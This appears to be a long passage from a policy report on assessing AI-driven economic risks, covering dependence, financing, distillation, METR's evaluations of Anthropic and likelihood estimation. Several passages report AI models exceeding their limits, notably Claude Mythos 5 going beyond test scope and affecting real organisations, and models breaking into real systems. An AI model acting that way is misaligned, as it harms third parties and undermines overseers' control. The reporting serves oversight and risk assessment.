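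All three studies use data from 2025 or earlier and mostly concern chatbots, which help with a task but rarely complete a whole job. They are good evidence that the first wave of AI did not cause mass unemployment, but poor evidence about agents that can work for a day without help. An assessor should still consider this route and look first at the hiring of young workers, where the effects seem to appear earliest.

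### Dependence that another state can exploit

A government that can order its companies to stop serving another country may be able to harm that country just by threatening to do so. If the threat succeeds, there is no outage, and the damage is a worse trade agreement or an abandoned policy. An assessor who looks only for interrupted services would miss this.

The order could take effect the same day for a model that runs in a foreign company's data centres. Chips already installed would keep working, however, and the shortage would grow as they wore out or demand increased. The Bank of England notes that much of the semiconductor supply chain is in East Asia and that a few specialised companies dominate many parts of it. A blockade or trade dispute in the region could hold back AI worldwide.

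Anthropic's withdrawal from EU institutions is the most direct evidence that one government's rules can remove a model from another country's banks, because the company gave US export controls as its reason. It doesn't show that the US government was trying to extract anything from Europe.

A state that used this power would also harm its own companies, which would lose revenue at a time when many have large debts. Customers in other countries would begin looking for alternatives and might turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A country that already had a copy of such a model and enough chips to run it would be much harder to threaten. The copy would gradually fall behind newer models, but it would still be useful for routine work such as processing invoices.

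### Theft and copying

A developer may spend billions on a model, only for someone else to obtain much of its value for far less. They might steal the model or use distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. The copier can then charge less, the original developer earns less to invest in its next model, and the developer's home country loses part of its technological lead. Distillation takes months, and the economic damage probably takes years. Theft is quicker, and thieves can also remove the model's safeguards and use it for attacks.

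The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The accusation deserves weight because it is official and names the companies. But the agencies belong to a government that is competing with China, and the accusation isn't an estimate of economic loss.

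It is also uncertain how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes a US official who considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

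Whether copying a model is a harm depends on whose economy is being assessed. An American official may see lost exports and a smaller lead over China. In a country with no frontier developer, cheaper copies lower firms' costs and give them a second source of supply, making them less vulnerable to American pressure. Its government may still worry about hidden flaws in a copied model or about its own companies' trade secrets, but it shouldn't adopt the American estimate of the damage.

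### Which routes an AI regulator can reach

Some of these harms come from what models can do, and others from how the industry is financed and organised. Better agents make simultaneous selling and rapid job losses more likely. An investment collapse or the bankruptcy of a developer that half a country relies on could happen even if every model were perfectly safe.

The distinction isn't always clear. The Bank of England describes how an advance in AI capability caused trouble in the market early in 2026, when new models made investors doubt the future of software companies. Its July report still covers AI financing and frontier models in separate chapters, and leaves the labour market to later work. The Bank can examine both subjects because its task is to protect the financial system, whatever the source of the threat.

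Most AI regulators do not have this freedom. An investment collapse would be hard to fit into the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, and the American state laws do not cover a collapse of any size.

There are good reasons not to make AI regulators responsible for preventing a collapse caused by AI companies' debt. Their expertise is in testing models, few of their staff can value a bond, and central banks already monitor the debt. A regulator with this responsibility might also hesitate to restrict a heavily indebted company's model, because the restriction could cause a collapse.

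If AI regulators ignore finance completely, some of the most useful facts may go uncollected. A central bank can ask domestic banks how much they have lent to AI companies, but it usually has no power over a foreign developer. An AI regulator that already deals with that developer could ask how many months its cash would last and who would run its models if it became insolvent. The regulator could pass the answers to financial authorities without taking responsibility for share prices.

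Financial regulators have the opposite difficulty with agents, because they know how markets work but would need help to test the models behind the agents. Breeden said in June that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having humans approve everything agents do is unlikely to be realistic, as The News International's *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability* (2026) reports.

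### How the routes compare and combine

| Route | Speed | Main source of harm | Best evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model fails or disappears | Minutes to weeks | Industry structure | Anthropic's withdrawal of models from EU institutions | Little use yet in critical functions |
| Agents react alike | Minutes to days | Capability, and reliance on a few models | 22% of surveyed UK financial firms have agents with conditional autonomy | Very little autonomous trading so far |
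| AI investment collapses | Days for shares, months for output | Financing | Over $4 trillion of hyperscaler debts and commitments | UK banks have passed harsher tests |
| Rapid job losses | Months to years | Capability | 13% relative fall in employment of young US workers in exposed occupations | No clear effect on employment as a whole |
| Pressure from another state | Same day for hosted models, slower for chips | Industry structure | Access lost because of US export controls | High cost to the state that uses it |
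| Theft and copying | Months to years | Capability and industry structure | US accusations against six Chinese companies | Cheaper models benefit other economies |
| Cyberattack | Hours to weeks | Capability | AI models completed simulated attacks on company networks | The simulations had no active defenders |

One route can set off another, even if they are listed in separate rows. In the invented country with three payroll companies, suppose there is a 10% chance of an investment collapse in any year, and the developer of the payroll model has a 2% chance of going out of business in a normal year. An assessor who treats the two events as unrelated would multiply these figures and put the chance of both at 0.2%.

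But the developer depends on borrowed money, so a collapse might raise its chance of failure from 2% to 30%. With a 10% chance of a collapse, the chance of both events is then 3%, which is 15 times the first estimate. The consequences would also be worse than those of an ordinary bankruptcy. A competitor would probably buy a developer that failed in a good year and keep the model running, but in a collapse competitors are short of money too, and the payroll companies can't easily borrow to pay for a replacement. If the payroll companies have also dismissed the clerks who used to calculate tax by hand, the fall in share prices could leave people on another continent without their wages.

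## Gathering evidence on capabilities, use and dependence

To judge how realistic each listed route to harm is, an assessor needs evidence on what the models can do, what people use them for, and who would struggle without them. Developers know most about their models' capabilities, and customers know most about how they use the models. Often nobody knows the full extent of dependence, because each firm knows its own suppliers but not its competitors'.

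### What capability tests measure

A capability test gives a model a task whose result somebody can check. In a capture-the-flag test, for example, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The UK AI Security Institute uses these tests and the 32-step simulated attack that the ESRB relied on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the institute tested Claude Mythos 5 this way, the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Testing without safeguards makes sense for assessing a worst case, since someone who stole the model could also remove them, but the result may overstate what an ordinary customer could get a model to do.

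Tests of autonomous work measure the length of tasks a model can finish without help. METR, a nonprofit, fits a curve relating a model's chance of success on software tasks to the time people need for the same tasks. The model's "time horizon" is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always much shorter, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has even odds of finishing an eight-hour task, and that its odds double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then two to one at four hours and four to one, or 80%, at two hours. The headline figure for this model would be eight hours, a full day's work, but a bank that wants to let it handle payments unchecked should assume two hours at most, and would probably want better odds than that.

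The choice of tasks limits what such a test can show. METR's original set had 170 tasks, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises their realism. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person no more than 30 seconds, and seven were AI research problems that take at least eight hours. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Each is still about 3% of the long tasks, so a few lucky results could move the estimate. METR concentrates on software because success is easy to check, so the tests reveal little about whether a model could run a customs office.

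METR's most detailed recent evaluation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much faster the company was improving its models than before. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR didn't try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic supplied the scores, and METR could include even a model that was never released, dating it by the day most employees got access to it.

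Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other developers' models gives 1.4. After also weighing interviews and internal data, most of the METR team settled on about two, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

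The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later growth look more impressive. Models also now get nearly everything right on many benchmarks. If one model scores 98% and its successor 99%, the test can't show how much better the successor is at harder work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

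The finding matters to an economic regulator mainly because it means other evidence goes out of date sooner. When progress is twice as fast as before, an authority that updates its assessment every year misses as much progress between editions as it used to miss in two years.

A precise test score doesn't measure economic harm. Suppose a model breaks into 80% of simulated networks, real defenders stop 19 out of 20 attacks that would have worked in the simulation, and criminals attack 50 payment companies a year. We would expect two break-ins a year. If the next model scores 90%, that number barely changes. If the new model is also so cheap that criminals make 500 attempts, we would expect 22 or 23. Nearly all of the increase comes from the lower price, which isn't part of the score. Whether those break-ins cost thousands or billions depends on which companies they hit and how quickly customers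 can pay some other way.

### How people use the models

Adoption surveys are the usual source of evidence on AI use, but they can mislead even when everybody answers honestly. Suppose 400 of a country's 1,000 firms use AI agents. Those firms find the survey interesting and 60% of them reply, compared with 30% of the others. The survey office receives 240 replies from users and 180 from non-users, so it reports that 57% of firms use agents when the true figure is 40%. Managers may also not know which chatbots their staff use in a browser.

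Surveys that ask about effects are weaker evidence still. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models could not automate research. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence. In informal polls during the later assessment, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast as before. Both estimates could be right, because researchers who write code faster may still have to wait just as long for training runs.

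Developers' records don't rely on people's memories. A study by Anthropic, quoted on the website Ftrain, measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or a person interrupts it. The study found that 99.9% of these stretches lasted less than about 42 minutes, although METR had estimated that a model could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the figures directly, because METR's measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model runs. Still, an assessor who assumed that customers use everything a model can do would overestimate their dependence on it.

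Usage data is limited because each developer sees only its own customers, and a software company that serves 300 hospitals may appear as a single account. The data also excludes firms that run open-weight models themselves, and developers decide which data to publish.

Incident reports show what has gone wrong outside a laboratory, but they cover only the failures that somebody noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff came across records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found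 nothing else as serious.

A developer that searches less thoroughly would report fewer incidents and look safer, so an assessor should ask every developer how it searched as well as what it found. Having outsiders check a sample of the records also helps, because a model that reviews its own developer's records may miss the same things the developer does.

### Supplier registers and the concentration index

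Dependence is easiest to study in European finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. Firms must mark the contracts that support critical or important functions. For these functions, the standard template also covers the supplier's subcontractors, how easily the firm could replace the supplier, and whether it has an exit plan.

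National supervisors send the registers to the three European Supervisory Authorities, which use them to decide which suppliers are critical to the whole financial system. The authorities named the first 19 in November 2025. These suppliers included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops frontier models.

An assessor can match suppliers across registers to find common dependencies. Suppose two banks buy fraud-screening software from different companies that have built their products on the same AI model. The assessor can see this shared dependency only in the entries for subcontractors, which the ESRB cautions may be incomplete. The template has categories for cloud computing and data analysis but none for AI models, so the assessor may have to ask each software company which model it uses. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own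 machines may have no supplier to register. Hospitals and payroll companies are outside the Act, so an authority responsible for the whole economy would need its own survey or a legal power to ask them.

Once the assessor knows who uses what, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index gives a quick measure of concentration. Competition authorities calculate it by squaring each provider's market share, in per cent, and adding up the results. For three AI providers with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, it is:

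50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a market with one provider scores 10,000 and a market with ten equal providers scores 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The index can badly understate concentration when providers share suppliers. Suppose two of the three providers rent their computers from the same cloud company and the third uses a different one. An assessor who looks only at AI providers still gets 3,800, but the index for the cloud companies is higher.

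| AI providers on the same cloud | Market share resting on each cloud | Index for clouds | Most that one cloud failure could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 30, 20 | 3,800 | 50% |
| Those with 30% and 20% | 50, 50 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Those with 50% and 20% | 70, 30 | 5,800 | 70% |
| Those with 50% and 30% | 80, 20 | 6,800 | 80% |

When the two smaller providers share a cloud, the index rises by 1,200, although the worst single failure is no larger. A failure at either of two clouds could now disable half the market, whereas before only one cloud's failure could. The index combines the size of possible failures with the number of ways they could happen, so an assessor should report the largest possible failure separately.

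Market share is also a poor guide to importance. A provider with 20% of sales might serve every payment company in the country, while the market leader is used mostly for writing emails. High market concentration also matters less if customers can switch providers within an hour. It would be better to calculate shares separately for each essential function, at every level from model to data centre, and to record how long it would take to replace each provider.

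### What METR saw and the public didn't

Financial firms have to fill in their registers, but outsiders get much of the evidence on capability and use only because developers choose to share it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the "employee-like access" that the company gave METR in October 2026. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

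METR's reviews of Anthropic that autumn show how much an external review depends on its terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report on the danger that its models might act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight", and they didn't have the level of access that Anthropic had announced five days earlier. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. An unused veto still matters because the public would probably never see a review that a developer had blocked.

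METR had much better access for the November assessment. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could describe the redacted evidence only by type, such as estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details of what might slow the company down. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

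The redactions hid the evidence most useful for judging how soon more capable models will arrive. Without it, a finance ministry can't test METR's estimate or work out whether the acceleration is likely to last another year.

A companion review shows how a public summary can be accurate and still leave a wrong impression. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. No measure of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but readers of the public version could easily have assumed a much lower number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's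 July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic defends the redactions by saying that the missing details could help other developers speed up. This is partly a commercial concern, but faster rivals would also leave everyone else less time to prepare. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the evidence should be published so that outside scientists can read it and form their own views. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Without access to the evidence, outside scientists can't tell whether an evaluator was rigorous or just friendly to the developer.

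Assessments can sometimes avoid extensive redaction. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. The pilot covered AI agents used inside the companies, and information on that subject probably reveals less about how to build a better model.

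Neither side's argument justifies withholding evidence from a regulator that can protect secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic, but a standing legal power to demand evidence would be more useful than a single subpoena. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that California's law combines company disclosure with government powers to verify it. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself, if necessary with access to its source code. The European Supervisory Authorities can question and inspect suppliers they have named as critical, so naming an AI developer as critical would give financial authorities direct access to it.

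Even if a regulator can compel a company to provide evidence, the company may answer only what it was asked, whereas METR could ask researchers to explain what the numbers meant. A foreign developer could also leave the market rather than hand over its secrets, causing the loss of service the regulator was worried about. A sensible compromise would give the regulator all the evidence and have the developer justify each passage withheld from the public version, with a date on which the secrecy ends.

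### Government assessors or licensed private ones

Private organisations can usually start sooner than governments. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in six months, which METR could use without waiting for a parliament to pass a budget. But METR had to work under different terms from one review to the next. A government assessor takes longer to set up but can then demand the same data from every developer on the same day. Licensed private assessors, such as those proposed in the FRONTIER Act, could combine quick hiring with a legal right of access, though a legislature would first have to create the licence.

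Expertise is scarce everywhere, and the same people move between different kinds of organisation. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one is now at Anthropic, another at OpenAI, and a third at the California office that receives incident reports. METR works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. The UK institute shows that a government can build a strong team, but its testers made a mistake by deliberately leaving Claude Mythos 5 connected to the internet. As a result, in nine of 43 test runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The testers have since ended that practice.

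An assessor that holds trade secrets must protect them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A government office would be at least as attractive a target, particularly if it held the secrets of every developer and the supplier registers of every bank.

Voluntary evaluators are weakest on independence. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because some METR staff have close social ties to AI companies' employees and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has been open about such problems. It took no payment for the November assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models,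 and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. This candour makes its findings more believable, but Anthropic can still remove METR over a harsh report, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor for writing one.

A licence would help only partly, because if developers choose and pay their assessors, strict assessors may lose business to lenient ones. Government assessors don't depend on developers for business, but they may face political pressure, for example from a minister who wants the developer to build a data centre in their constituency. The safest arrangement is probably for a public authority to hold the legal powers, choose a private assessor for each developer, and pay it from a levy on the whole industry. The EU's AI Act already provides part of this arrangement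 by allowing the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The authority itself should map dependence on AI, because this requires confidential information from thousands of banks, hospitals and employers that a model-testing laboratory doesn't need to see.

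## Estimating likelihood when there is little history

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many thousands of fires. Nobody has a comparable record of frontier AI models stopping a country's payments, and evidence on capabilities, use and dependence doesn't give a probability by itself. An assessor can still estimate the likelihood by breaking the event into steps, by asking specialists in a structured way, or by describing events that have never happened and having someone else judge how likely they are. These methods overlap, because specialists usually have to supply some of the numbers in a step-by-step model, and they need a clearly described event to judge.

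### Breaking an event into steps

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's payment companies depend on one shared provider. Attackers make 40 serious attempts a year to break into it. Each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, and each breach has a 2% chance of stopping a critical function such as card payments. The expected number of stoppages a year is:

40 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.04

A rate of 0.04 stoppages a year means one every 25 years on average. If stoppages happen at random and independently of one another, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.04), or 3.9%. This is slightly below 4% because a few years would have more than one. The gap between the expected number and the chance of at least one grows as events become more common. An expected number of 0.6 means a 45% chance, not 60%.

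Suppose a new AI model triples the number of attempts and doubles the breach rate. Nobody has tested how well the provider's backups work, so the assessor also tries a lower and a higher value for the last step.

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of a breach | Chance a breach stops a critical function | Expected stoppages | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 40 | 5% | 2% | 0.04 | 3.9% |
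| After the new model | 120 | 10% | 2% | 0.24 | 21% |
| Same, with good backups | 120 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.06 | 6% |
| Same, with poor backups | 120 | 10% | 5% | 0.60 | 45% |

The new model multiplies the expected number of stoppages by six, but the uncertainty about backups spans a factor of ten, so the assessor would learn more from testing the provider's backups than from testing the AI model again. Finding the most uncertain number in this way is often more useful than the final probability.

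### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the steps gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose 10 of the original 40 attempts come from skilled groups, which get in 17% of the time and stop a critical function in 8% of their breaches. The other 30 come from ordinary criminals, who get in 1% of the time and never stop a function. Averaged over all 40 attempts, the chance of a breach is still 5%, and the chance that a breach would stop a function is still 2%. But skilled groups are responsible for most of the breaches, so the expected number of stoppages is 10 × 0.17 × 0.08, or 0.136, and the yearly chance of at least one is about 13% instead of 3.9%. For the last step, the assessor should have used the share of actual breaches that stop a function, which is 6.8%, instead of the 2% average over all attempts.

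Attacks can also depend on one another. If several gangs exploit the same software flaw, stoppages may come in groups of four, separated by long quiet periods. The expected number is still 0.04 a year, but the chance of having any stoppages in a given year falls to 1%, and a year that has any has four. Reporting only the yearly chance would make the risk seem to have fallen.

### Published models of AI-enabled cyber risk

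Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind, covering attacks from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The team first estimated these factors for attackers without useful AI, then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test tasks of a given difficulty.

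Nine cybersecurity specialists supplied the second set of estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values for each factor, discussed their reasons and then revised their answers. A single scenario could require 50 estimates from each person, so for the other scenarios the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the roles of five specialists. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from everyone's ranges to produce a spread of results. Each draw took all its values from one specialist to preserve links between that specialist's answers, such as pessimism about both the number of attackers and their skill.

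AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Where the team could compare the two, human specialists sometimes estimated an increase more than ten times as large as simulated specialists did. Risk appeared to fall in the other two scenarios partly because the simulated specialists gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out rare, very costly attacks that raise the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also had little data on failed attacks, because attackers and victims rarely publish it.

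The models have become outdated quickly too. The best AI model they considered could solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks they used. By July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues had rejected Cybench as too easy in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) because models were solving about 93% of it.

Anterola and colleagues used a similar formula to estimate the additional harm if the public had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Their central estimate was $67.9 billion a year worldwide. But they chose many of the inputs themselves as illustrations, ignored correlations between the stages of an attack, and left out the help that AI gives defenders. They also scaled the result to an estimate of global cybercrime damage that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and across that range the additional harm would run from about $14 billion to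 $136 billion a year.

Even the measured inputs are uncertain. GPT-5.5 completed the UK AI Security Institute's entire simulated attack in two out of ten trials. With so few trials, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

### Asking specialists

Expert elicitation uses specialists' judgement where data are missing, so it needs a well-defined question and a panel whose members know different things. Organisers normally ask each specialist for a best guess and a range, and collect the first answers privately so that nobody copies the most senior person. In a Delphi study, participants then see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own answers over several rounds.

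How the organisers combine the answers can matter as much as who gives them. Suppose five specialists estimate the chance that a breach of the payment provider stops a critical function, and answer 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 10%. The median is 1% and the average is 2.9%. With the new model's 12 expected breaches a year, the median gives an 11% yearly chance of a stoppage and the average gives 29%. The specialist who said 10% may be wrong or the only one who has seen the backups fail, so the assessor needs to read the specialists' reasons before choosing between the two figures.

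The largest recent exercise is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). They recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Each specialist rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24 AI risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

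The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as usual. The average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, which fell to 12% when the panel assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under the same assumption, inequality and unemployment still had an 11% chance, and no risk fell below 5%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's page, lists finance among the three most vulnerable sectors, along with information and national security.

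These results are good evidence that many specialists are seriously worried, but weak evidence about how often catastrophes will happen. Some participants nominated themselves, and only 20% of those invited directly or by colleagues completed the survey, so worried people may have been more likely to take part. Between 34 and 163 specialists rated each risk. For weapons and cyberattacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 27.5%, but it shows only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar people. A bigger panel would narrow the interval but would not correct a mistake shared by most of the field.

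The questions could also be interpreted differently. Saeri and colleagues didn't specify which mitigations they had in mind, so specialists could have imagined very different policies. The $100 billion threshold is low for worldwide losses over five years. If cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year and AI adds 4%, the extra losses reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. One specialist could call those accumulated losses catastrophic, while another might have been thinking of one enormous attack. An economic regulator would plan differently for gradual losses than for a single attack.

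The 24 answers also can't be added up to give the overall chance of a catastrophe, which depends on how the risks are related. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but if a single event would set off all 18, the chance would be only 10%. The panel didn't estimate this overall chance, and its categories overlap. For instance, an AI-assisted cyberattack could belong under "weapons and cyberattacks" or "dangerous capabilities".

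### How well specialists have forecast AI

A smaller survey, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), provides a rare check on such forecasts. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) when AI might remove the main obstacle to building a destructive worm, a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer without help. The obstacle is writing an "elite exploit", which spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control and works against widely used software. It would count as removed once AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write such an exploit within three months.

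The median specialist expected AI to pass Halstead and Righetti's test in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. They answered between July 2025 and January 2026. A few months later, Claude Mythos proved much better at writing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti didn't think AI had passed the test by July 2026, because no version without strong safeguards was public, but they wrote that both forecasts "now appear conservative". This was one question put to about 20 people, so it can't establish a general rule, but it shows how quickly even a carefully organised forecast of AI capabilities can become out of date.

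Specialists may underestimate how fast AI improves and still overestimate how often it causes a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did, though nobody yet knows which group is right about the long-term questions. An assessor therefore can't correct for bias by raising all estimates or lowering them all.

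One way around this is to forecast when AI will pass the test separately from how much the danger would grow if it did. Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents to assume that AI had passed the test and that the model was freely available. Under those assumptions, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. That result remains useful even if the forecast of when AI will pass the test is wrong. Respondents broadly agreed on the overall size of the risk but disagreed about its parts, such as how willing states would be to release a worm. Their agreement on the total may be partly luck, because someone who expects many incompetent attackers can arrive at the same number as someone who expects a few very good ones.

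An authority that plans to use a panel regularly could include questions whose answers will be known within months, such as how many attacks a provider will report next quarter. It would then learn whose estimates deserve more weight, at least for short-term forecasts.

### Imagining events that have never happened

Some of the most important events have no close precedent. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* describes a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid that leaves around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That would be about ten thousand times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. Records of smaller attacks are little help in estimating how likely such an event is, and a panel can't estimate the likelihood of an event that nobody has thought to describe.

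*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify and price catastrophes that have little or no precedent. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. One team writes detailed scenarios, which move events from the third group into the second. Insurance underwriters then estimate how often each scenario would occur and how large the loss would be. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again.

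The proposal builds on an American terrorism insurance programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario specifies a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, the radioactive material inside it and the wind direction, so that an insurer can look up which nearby buildings and employees it covers. This precedent supports only half of the proposal, however, because the passage that Carpenter and colleagues quote requires estimates of losses but not of the likelihood of an attack. Underwriters have no special data on the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, so their estimates of frequency may be little better than anyone else's.

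Suppose no AI fault has ever stopped wages from being paid in a certain country. An assessor who relied on history alone would put the rate at zero. The writers describe three ways it could happen, which the underwriters expect once every 50, 100 and 200 years respectively. These rates add up to 0.035 events a year, or a 3.4% chance of at least one event in a given year. They then estimate the loss from each, and combining the losses with the rates gives a range of possible annual losses.

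A likelihood estimate built from a list of scenarios leaves out any scenario that is not on the list. Two teams can roughly estimate how many are missing by writing lists separately and counting the scenarios that appear on both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish they catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one team lists 12 scenarios, the other lists 10 and six are the same, the full list probably has about 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 entries. The teams have found 16, so about four are missing. The true number missing is likely to be higher, because both teams will think of the obvious scenarios first and may share blind spots.

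A vivid story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. If a scenario depends on five independent details that each have a 50% chance, the chance of all five is about 3%. Underwriters should therefore estimate how often anything similar could happen, not just how likely the exact story is. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping underwriters independent of the scenario writers, which also makes it easier for underwriters to say that a frightening scenario is nearly impossible.

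### What incident counts add

An assessor can revise an estimate up or down as new incidents are recorded. Suppose the original figure of 40 attempts a year on the payment provider was a judgement, and the assessor trusts it about as much as six months of good records. It then counts as 20 attempts in six months. If the provider records 25 more in the next three months, the total is 45 attempts in nine months, or 60 a year. With the original 5% and 2% unchanged, the yearly chance of a stoppage rises from 3.9% to 5.8%. Using only the new records would give 100 attempts a year and a 9.5% chance of a stoppage.

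A few years without a stoppage are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If an assessor considers annual estimates of 3.9% and 21% equally plausible, the chance of three years without a stoppage is 89% under the lower estimate and 49% under the higher one. Observing three such years therefore raises the probability of the lower estimate only from 50% to about 65%. Attempts and minor breaches are more informative because they happen more often.

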